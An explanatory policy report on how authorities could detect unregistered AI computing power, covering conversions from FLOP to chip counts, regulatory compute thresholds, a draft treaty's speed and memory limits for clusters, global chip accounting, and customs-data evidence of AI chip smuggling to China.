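# Finding unregistered AI computing power from network traffic, electricity use and chip records

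## What unregistered AI compute is and what traces it leaves

Unregistered AI compute (computing power) means AI chips, or uses of them, that a rule requires someone to declare but that nobody has declared. Most proposed international agreements on powerful AI would work by controlling hardware, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Chips are practical to control because they are physical objects that an inspector can count and a government can withhold, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. One company, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead, but preferred chips because electricity has too many other uses and a stored algorithm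 takes up almost no space. A system of declarations is only as good as the authority's ability to notice missing ones, which the methods below are meant to provide.

### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that carries out very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Other AI chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company NVIDIA. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry.

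The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A job's size is measured in total FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second.

Chips do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a huge body of text or other data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the computation needed for training, which is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or a fragment of one). Two of these operations run the model forward and four work out the corrections. Inference needs only the two that run the model forward. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 floating-point operations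 (FLOP). Inference has no fixed total because requests keep arriving, so it is better described by the speed of the chips running the service.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A building full of busy AI chips is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a large training run is under way.

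Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers) by the H100's rate. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These ratios come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI describes them as an imperfect proxy for real performance.

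A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task. A data center is the building, which may hold several clusters. Baker and colleagues also use "cluster" for chips in many places, provided one party controls them all, because a large inference service does not have to run at a single site. Training can also be spread across sites, which is called distributed training. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

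### From FLOP to a number of chips

An authority whose rule sets a limit in FLOP has to work out how many chips to look for. The calculation divides the whole job by what one chip gets done:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds)

NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations (FLOP) a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and that large training runs generally don't use, so the usual figure is half that, 989 trillion, or about 10^15. Utilization is the share of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic; chips lose the rest waiting for data and for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises aiming above 40%. At 40% utilization, one H100 does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A training run of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in several proposed agreements,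 therefore needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days.

All of these inputs can move. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | FLOP per H100 over the run | H100s for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3,200 |
| Utilization of 56% | 4.4 × 10^21 | 2,300 |
| Utilization of 21% | 1.6 × 10^21 | 6,100 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 6.2 × 10^21 | 1,600 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^21 | 9,600 |
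| 270 days | 9.3 × 10^21 | 1,100 |

Both utilization figures come from real training runs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s, a small cluster, where chips spend less time waiting for one another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a pretraining run on B300s, a newer NVIDIA chip, and 18% when the average includes warm-up after restarts. A B300's 16-bit peak is more than twice the H100's, so at 21% it still does more useful work per second than an H100 does at 40%. About 2,700 B300s would complete the same job in 90 days, so an inspector who counts machines also has to know which chip they contain.

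The 8-bit row probably matters most for current practice, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats 8-bit training as the norm among leading developers. Epoch AI also finds that leading language-model runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs beyond about nine months make poor economic sense. The chip count is therefore somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, with 3,200 as a reasonable middle value.

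A cluster of 3,200 H100s is small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 160,000 H100s on the assumptions of the first row. The largest data center it tracks has the power of roughly 700,000 H100s, more than 200 times as many as the smaller cluster. Training a model of a given ability also takes fewer chips as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. An authority that cares about what a model can do, and not about FLOP as such, will have to keep lowering its limit and looking for smaller clusters.

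### A hidden cluster or a hidden use

Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Either declaration can be incomplete, and the two kinds of omission require different methods to detect. Its subgoals include verifying that there are no undeclared clusters (2B) and that declared clusters have no undeclared uses (2A).

With a hidden cluster, the authority does not know where to look or whether there is anything to find. The chips may be in a separate building or in an undeclared hall of a known data center. With a hidden use, the authority knows where the chips are and how many there are, but not what they were used for. The natural approach is compute accounting, which checks that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done. The accounting has to be fairly exact. In a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s,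 a secret run on 3,200 of them takes up about 3% of capacity, so records or power readings with a 5% error would not reveal it.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. A cloud company can declare every chip truthfully while a customer's training run goes unreported. Baker and colleagues list deciding whether to blame the provider or the customer in such a case among the broader difficulties of verification.

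Tools that can find a cluster rarely show how it is used, and vice versa. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record what passes between a cluster and the outside world, as evidence of how the cluster was used. It places undeclared clusters "fully outside" its scope, understandably, since a recorder can only be attached to a cable that has been found. A satellite image can reveal a building but not the work done inside it.

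An authority needs to do each of these jobs well. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route with the least risk, so the whole system is roughly as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part. A violator could also do half the work in a hidden cluster and half as hidden use, staying under the limit in each. Baker and colleagues therefore propose searching for each kind of violation at a smaller size than the rule forbids, for example half, which is 1,600 chips in the worked example.

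Koopmanschap and Barten think the hidden cluster is the harder problem, and the one that gets harder fastest as limits fall. If an authority cannot establish what the chips in a known facility are doing, it can have the power cut as a last resort, but it cannot do that to a facility it has never heard of. They judge that sites that don't try to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much worse below that. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single open analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the 3,200-chip cluster is only about a third of that size. Scher and Thiergart conclude that authorities should mainly follow chips from the factory onward and not count on discovering secret buildings. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because informants and intelligence work can expose either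 kind of violation, though they rate the effectiveness of both methods as unclear.

### The traces and who holds the records

Assembling several thousand AI chips involves many outside parties, most of which keep records. Chip designers, server makers and distributors have records of sales, customs offices have records of shipments that cross a border, and banks have records of payments. The payments are large. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 3,200-chip cluster, which draws a few megawatts, would cost well over $100 million.

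Local governments hold the building permits. A data center in the United States normally also needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute, and the application often gives their number and capacity. The electricity company holds the meter readings and the request for a grid connection. The evidence of heat is in images rather than documents, which show warm surfaces or the cooling equipment around a building. Satellite operators sell these images, and governments also collect their own.

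Internet providers and the site's own network staff can hold flow records, which log the endpoints, time and volume of a connection but not its content. Employers hold payroll records, but the staff's memories are more useful to an investigator. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists AI researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people involved.

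The traces differ in how clearly they point to AI and in when they appear. A purchase of 3,200 H100s is very likely for an AI cluster, though the owner may have simply forgotten to declare it, while a load of a few megawatts could belong to a factory or a hospital campus. Purchases, payments and permits come months before the chips run, whereas electricity use, heat and traffic appear only once they are running, when a 90-day job may be half done.

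Epoch AI uses news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images to find AI data centers. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). The missing compute is not evidence of concealment, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the usual threshold for inclusion as roughly 100 megawatts, far above the cluster in the example. However, most owners in the database were not hiding their sites, and many had announced them.

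### Who looks, and what they can get at

A record that one authority can easily get may be a state secret to another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose consent they require.

| Group | Whose agreement it needs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Little or none from the suspected country | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
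| Access-dependent methods | The suspected country | Inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Countries and companies that make advanced chips | Chip location tracking, automatic reporting by chips |

The grouping is designed for rival states and hardly fits a domestic regulator. Where the law allows, a domestic regulator can order an electricity company, a bank or a cloud provider to hand over records, and can send inspectors. Wasil and colleagues, for example, count energy monitoring among the methods a state can use alone, but one of the two routes they describe is obtaining foreign grid data by espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten list energy monitoring as needing the utility's cooperation, which is an ordinary request for a regulator to make in its own country. A domestic regulator also tends to have an easier task because it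 is dealing with companies, which Scher and Thiergart argue are generally less capable than states at hiding things, more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers.

An export-control agency sees license applications and shipping records, so it knows a good deal about a chip up to the sale but much less afterward, when the chip is in another country and inspecting it requires the cooperation of the buyer or the host government. Wasil and colleagues suggest following the model of the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

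A treaty partner has satellites, intelligence services and whatever powers the treaty grants, which can be substantial. The New START nuclear treaty, for example, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. But the suspected party is a government, which may be able to stop its own utilities, banks and permit offices from sharing information. Whistleblowers matter more in this setting, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, because they provide information that foreign inspectors could not otherwise get. Under the same draft agreement, the international body would conduct only limited interviews, mainly to spot-check what each country reports about itself.

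An authority's access also determines which of the two violations it can hope to find. National technical means can help find a hidden cluster, but Wasil and colleagues concede that they do little against violations in software, which include hidden uses. Detecting a hidden use requires on-site inspectors or chips that log and report their own activity. Even inspectors would probably need such logs to recognize a forbidden training run. Advanced chips without these features are already in circulation, and Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting them or phasing them out.

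## Deciding what must be registered

Whether a cluster counts as unregistered depends on the rule. The 3,200 H100s in the worked example would violate one of the rules below, fall below the limit in another and be outside the scope of the rest. Each rule sets a limit on either training runs, measured in total FLOP, or clusters, usually measured in operations per second. The model's developer is responsible for complying with a run limit, and whoever has the chips is responsible for complying with a cluster limit. Cluster limits are more useful for a search because they apply as soon as the chips are in place, whereas under a run limit an authority has nothing to look for until someone plans a run.

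### Current and proposed limits

US Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, used both kinds of limit. It required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster was large if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations per second.

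These figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), that raised the networking figure to 300 Gbit/s and no longer required the machines to be in one data center. The order's figure was 100 Gbit/s, though some later papers give it as 300. The difference probably mattered little for new AI clusters, since links of 400 Gbit/s or more are standard in modern data centers, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House (2025) later confirmed to Congress, and the department never issued a final rule.

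The European Union's AI Act sets a lower limit, 10^25 FLOP, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman, it requires transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

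*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, sets the strictest limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

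Countries would also have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, giving its location and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 Gbit/s or work together on a task. Countries would therefore have to register three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

The table converts each run limit into H100s working for 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

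| Rule | Limit on training runs | H100s for 90 days | Limit on clusters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | 32,000 (32) | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3,200 | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 32,000 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 32,000 | None | Due to take effect January 2027 |
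| Draft treaty | 10^24 banned, 10^22 needs approval | 320 and 3 | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

Only the revoked order and the draft treaty require anyone to register hardware. The three laws concern models, so owning 200,000 undeclared H100s does not in itself break any of them. An authority enforcing the EU limit is looking for an undeclared model, and a hidden cluster is at most a clue to one. The authority also has to rely on what developers report. As Ansari points out, neither the European nor the American rules came with an independent technical way to check the figures.

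Cluster limits can be ambiguous too. A limit of 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but about 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. Neither American text specified which to use, so it was unclear whether 70,000 H100s exceeded the limit. The draft treaty avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, which gives an H100 nearly the same score in both formats.

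### What a low or a high limit costs

The number of sites each limit would catch depends on how the world's chips are divided among sites. The draft treaty assumes a Pareto distribution, in which a few sites are very large and most are small. The estimate below uses the same distribution for a world with 30 million H100-equivalents, a round number for illustration, in which the largest site has 700,000. The shape of the curve comes from assuming that sites above 100 megawatts (about 70,000 H100-equivalents) hold 46% of the world's AI compute, the share Epoch AI estimates its database covers. The ranges come from Epoch AI's interval of 30% to 79% for that share.

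| Register every site above | Estimated sites | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 50 | 30–80 |
| 10,000 | 360 | 260–360 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 | 650–2,700 |
| 16 | 46,000 | 2,700–120,000 |

All the counts rise in proportion to the total number of chips. The counts in the top two rows change little with the shape of the curve, but the count in the last row could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a government that adopted the treaty's limit would not know in advance how big its register would be. For comparison, the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies were above its proposed limits, but one company can own many sites, and there were far fewer chips then.

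A high limit keeps the reporting burden low, but it misses a lot of computing power. The notice in the Federal Register put the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Counted in 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster of that size reaches only a third of the order's cluster limit, so its owner would not have had to report it. The developer would have had to report the run, but if it had failed to do so, the register would have held no record of the run or the cluster.

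Scher and Thiergart thought the order's cluster limit was probably too high to track compute effectively. They also worried about distributed training, since 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each might together do the work of one with 100,000, even though each would fall below a limit of 10,000.

A low limit increases the burden on everyone. If each of 46,000 sites spent 40 hours a year on paperwork, the total would be 1.8 million hours. Scher and Thiergart add that monitoring may infringe on privacy if it reaches consumer hardware and create security risks if it reaches military data centers, although they expect the danger from AI to outweigh these harms in most cases. A low limit also makes the search harder. The more small owners a rule covers, the more of them will fail to register because they don't know about it, so a missing registration becomes weaker evidence of intent.

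The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is partly an attempt to avoid this. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. The limit also reflects how slowly a cluster of that size would train a model. At 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the draft treaty treats a banned run on an unregistered cluster as impractical. However, a fixed limit covers ever smaller installations as chips improve. By the specifications Rahman lists for NVIDIA's newer GB200 rack, eight of its chips already exceed 16 H100-equivalents, and eight chips fit in a single server.

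An authority also can't easily find the smallest sites if their owners don't report them. According to the commentary on the draft treaty, clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, clusters of 1,000 may or may not be, and clusters below 100 would be quite difficult to find. The commentary therefore sets out a schedule that starts with clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, goes down to 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, and reaches 16 only in the second year. For the smallest clusters, the register would depend mostly on honest owners and sales records.

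A hardware register with a cutoff of 500 to 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a feasible middle course for an authority concerned with the EU's 10^25 limit. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the limit in 16-bit arithmetic, as would a cluster of 500 in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's analysis finds that runs longer than nine months make poor economic sense, so the register would cover most single clusters that could plausibly exceed the limit. On the estimate above, it would have some 2,000 to 3,500 entries. That is a lot of sites, but countries already keep registers of that size for other industrial facilities.

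### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

The most familiar objection to compute limits is that algorithms keep improving. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in a little over four. The price of chips for the same amount of computation also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the cost of matching that model falls almost fourfold each year. The efficiency estimate dates from 2024, and Scher and Thiergart warned that automating AI research could speed up progress.

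If an authority lowers its limit to keep pace, its list of sites will grow quickly. Lowering the limit from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents expands the list from about 360 sites to 2,100, and the additional sites are harder to find.

Scher and Thiergart also give the usual reply that everyone, including those with the most compute, can use the better algorithms. The largest users should then still have the most capable models, so a regulator concerned with the most advanced models at any given time can keep watching those users. On this view, the limit should go up. Ansari cites figures showing that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's limit to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Rahman cites an Epoch AI count of more than 30 models trained at about the scale of the EU limit by 2025.

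So the same 10^25 threshold can be too high for one purpose and too low for another. The reply works if the worry is about new and unfamiliar abilities, which will probably appear first in the largest models. It does not help much with abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, because a model that can help design a pathogen is still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere.

The draft treaty would instead restrict research that makes algorithms better. Rahman, after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, assumes that efficiency would still grow by 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, a tenfold drop would take almost six years, and the limits would last nearly three times as long. But a few people with little equipment can do such research, so this part of the treaty would be harder to verify than a count of chips.

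Any fixed number will need changing, and some rules make this easier than others. The EU's Act allows updates but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for making them automatically. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

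### Later training and inference

Developers no longer get all of a model's ability from pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. They also train the model further on particular tasks (post-training) and let it use more computation for each answer. A limit that counted only pre-training would miss both.

Post-training is the easier of the two to include because it is still training and its FLOP can be counted. The proposed American rule in the Federal Register defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training because many capable models are already available to download. Nobody can stop people from using them, but a government might prevent large modifications.

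The treaty's hardware limit does not fit its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP very well. On the same assumptions that give two years for 10^24 FLOP, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 in about 73 days, so someone could break the post-training limit without ever having a cluster that needed registering.

Inference is the harder case because a model can often do better if it reasons at length or produces many answers and selects the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could compute for longer when answering. No law in the table above would cover that second model. Ansari finds that none of the limits in the EU's Act, the American order and the UK's voluntary approach account for inference.

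This objection is strong against limits on training runs but much weaker against a register of clusters. A company needs many chips to serve such a model to many users, and those chips count toward a cluster limit whether they are training or answering requests. The American order required owners to report clusters capable of large-scale training, whether or not they trained anything. A hardware register would not show what the chips were doing, but inspectors could use it to decide where to ask.

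The remaining gap is small-scale hardware. Scher and Thiergart point out that a personal laptop can already run small models. If one of those models became dangerous, no workable register would cover the hardware it runs on, and an authority would have to rely on other measures.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Even a perfectly measured FLOP count is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Hooker, a critic of compute limits whom Ansari cites, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Scher and Thiergart call compute a "highly imperfect proxy", though they build much of their own verification scheme around limits on pre-training. The American order allowed for this problem by setting the limit for biological models a thousand times lower than for others. Training a biological model at that limit,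 10^23 FLOP, takes only about 32 H100s for 90 days, and only the treaty's cluster limit is low enough to catch that.

The reasons for using compute anyway are mostly practical. In the commentary on the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the compute in advance, and an outsider can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. Tests of a finished model are better evidence of danger, but they can be done only after the training run the authority wanted to know about.

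Most of the writers Ansari surveys fall in between. Pistillo and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to compute limits than Hooker is, want regulators to combine these limits with capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari concludes that the limits are useful for a first screening but not enough for a whole system of regulation.

How much the inaccuracy matters depends on what happens to a model above the limit. If developers have to file a report, the developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on such a model could stop useful work, so the draft treaty allows exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The inaccuracy matters least for a hardware register, because registering a cluster does not imply that anything done on it is dangerous.

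### A limit on memory

According to Rahman, every earlier limit on clusters measured size by computing speed alone. Such limits miss some clusters because chips with the same total speed can have very different amounts of memory. A slower cluster takes longer to train a large model, but it can still do so if it has enough memory to hold the model during training. The chips have to store the parameters, the corrections to them and other working data, which comes to about 15 bytes per parameter in Rahman's examples.

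A registration limit based only on speed would miss some large groups of older chips. NVIDIA's older A100 chip has about a third of the H100's speed, but the version with more memory has 80 gigabytes (GB), the same as the H100. Fifty of these A100s are just below 16 H100-equivalents in speed, so they would not need registering. Yet they have 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s, and could train a model more than twice as large as 16 H100s could.

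This matters most for distributed training, where each site normally holds a copy of the whole model. If the sites have little memory, the model has to be small, and a small model gains less and less from additional training. The alternative is to divide the model among several sites, which is less efficient over ordinary internet connections.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore announced a change to the draft treaty in April. The draft now requires registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 GB). This lowers the largest unregistered A100 cluster from 50 chips to 16. Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates that the largest model an unregistered site could train would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the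 same quality.

The effect on cost is less certain, though its direction is easier to trust than its size. MIRI wrote that the change nearly doubles the cost, while Rahman's full paper, published the following month, gives an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both figures come from a simulator that Rahman fitted to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and then extended to much larger runs.

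Rahman thinks the burden on everyone else would be small, because ordinary workstations and single eight-chip H100 servers have well under 1,280 GB of memory. But some small owners would be affected. Three eight-chip servers with 80 GB A100s have 1,920 GB of memory but are slower in total than eight H100s, and a university laboratory could easily own them. The register would therefore include more sites than an estimate based on speed alone suggests.

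The main benefit of the memory limit is that evading it would take more sites, and so more purchases, buildings and technicians, any of which might bring the operation to an authority's attention. Evasion would still be possible, and Rahman does not claim otherwise.

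## Counting the chips that were made, sold and shipped

A register lists only the chips that owners have reported. An authority can estimate how many others exist by estimating how many chips the world has made and subtracting the ones it can account for. The method works for the whole world, one country or a single customer, but is far more accurate for a single customer.

### The subtraction and its errors

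The count starts at the plants needed for AI chip production, which Scher and Thiergart put at fewer than 20. A plant etches many chips onto each silicon wafer, and some of them don't work. Output is the number of wafers multiplied by the chips per wafer and by the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Companies guard their yields closely, and assuming a yield of 75% when the true figure is 70% overestimates output by about 7%. An authority without access to the plants can make a rougher estimate by dividing the chip designers' revenue by the average chip price.

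The authority then follows the chips out of the factory. Sales records give the first buyer, and customs records give the borders a shipment crossed. With these it can divide the world total among countries and owners, and estimate how many chips are still in warehouses or on their way to a customer. The last step is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips that have failed − chips unsold or in transit

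Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table uses that figure as the number made. All the other figures, including the 5% failure rate, are illustrative assumptions.

| | H100-equivalents | Error | Error in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 22.0 million | 5% | 1.1 million |
| At declared sites | 19.7 million | 1% | 0.2 million |
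| Failed | 1.1 million | 50% | 0.55 million |
| Unsold or in transit | 0.5 million | 40% | 0.2 million |
| Missing | 0.7 million | | 1.3 million |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 1.3 million. The authority therefore estimates that 0.7 million chips are missing, give or take 1.3 million, so there could be 2 million hidden chips or none. Most of the uncertainty comes from production, where a 5% error amounts to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 340 clusters of 3,200 chips.

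If better factory data cut the production error to 1%, the combined error would fall to about 0.66 million chips, and the missing 0.7 million would be just detectable. The number of failed chips would then be the least certain figure. Owners discard broken chips without telling anyone and could easily claim that a diverted chip had broken, so an authority would want to see the failed chips or proof that they were destroyed.

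Even then, the world total could reveal only very large diversions. A single cluster of 3,200 H100s is about 1/7,000 of the stock, and production estimates are unlikely to be that precise.

The subtraction works much better for one customer. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. NVIDIA cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is too large to be a counting error, but it does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

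### Following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking data centers because the data centers that matter could be small. With distributed training, each site might hold only 5,000 H100s, which draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. They think a government could hide such a site fairly easily. The government would not need a new building, since about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

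They also argue that chips are closer than data centers to what the rules cover. In 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. That share has surely fallen since, but inspectors who visited every data center would still spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips. Some of those buildings would house classified government networks, which few countries would let foreigners inspect. Watching a small number of chip factories looks easier.

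Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data center construction, and they think that focusing on data centers may be enough for a domestic regulator.

The argument is strongest for chips that have not been made yet. Tracking chips from the factory onward misses the millions that left before tracking began. To find those, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes combining sales records and mandatory reporting with intelligence work, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Several of these methods still involve looking for buildings. The problem should shrink as the untracked chips become outdated. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips can do per watt is multiplied by about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a chip four years behind the best needs more than six times as much electricity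 for the same job, though a violator who cares more about secrecy than cost can still use it.

Domestic production is harder to count. A country that designs and makes its own AI chips need not leave any foreign sales or customs records, so other countries can count its output only if it lets inspectors into its factories or if their intelligence services are good. Scher and Thiergart assume a treaty that both sides want to work, which makes access to the factories possible, but an export-control agency has no such access.

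Stockpiles add to the uncertainty, because a country may have far more chips than its factories could have produced. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS. An estimate of China's supply based on the output of Chinese factories would have missed them all.

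The count also depends on which chips qualify as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart adopt the definition in US export rules, which is based on a chip's performance and whether its maker markets it for data centers. They warn that someone might one day pool consumer gaming chips for a training run, though they expect informants or intelligence services would notice an attempt on that scale.

### What customs records show

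No authority has yet tried to account for all the world's AI chips, but many researchers have tried to estimate how many reached China despite American export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The researchers' estimates are the best available test of chip accounting. They show how well outsiders can trace chips, but not how well they can find a secret cluster, because a Chinese company with smuggled chips may have no reason to hide them from its own government.

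Exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment, so one approach is to compare their records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The $3.2 billion gap makes sense if exporters mislabeled chips that importers declared accurately. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to mislabel them. Exporters in Malaysia have a strong reason to do so, especially since July 2025, when the country began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export advanced American AI chips (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025).

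Trade records rarely match perfectly, even when no one is smuggling. Goods may leave in one year and arrive in the next, and importers often include freight and insurance in the price. Countries also differ in how they record goods that travel through a third country. Malaysia might record a server as an export to Hong Kong, while China records it as an import from Malaysia because it was made there.

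Trade between the United States and China gives a sense of the normal mismatch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's customs BoP gap is not a customs problem*, the United States recorded on average about 14% more imports from China than China recorded as exports from 2010 to 2019. Since 2020 the gap has been about 3.5% in the other direction. China's figure for Malaysian servers is more than six times Malaysia's. That is a very large difference, even though figures for a single product are bound to be noisier than those for all trade between two giant economies. Smuggling is the most plausible explanation for much of it, though probably not all.

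A sum of money also gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips. In the largest American prosecution, the servers cost about $31,000 per chip, and at that price $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. Smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so if the importers declared what they had paid, the number would be between 50,000 and 70,000.

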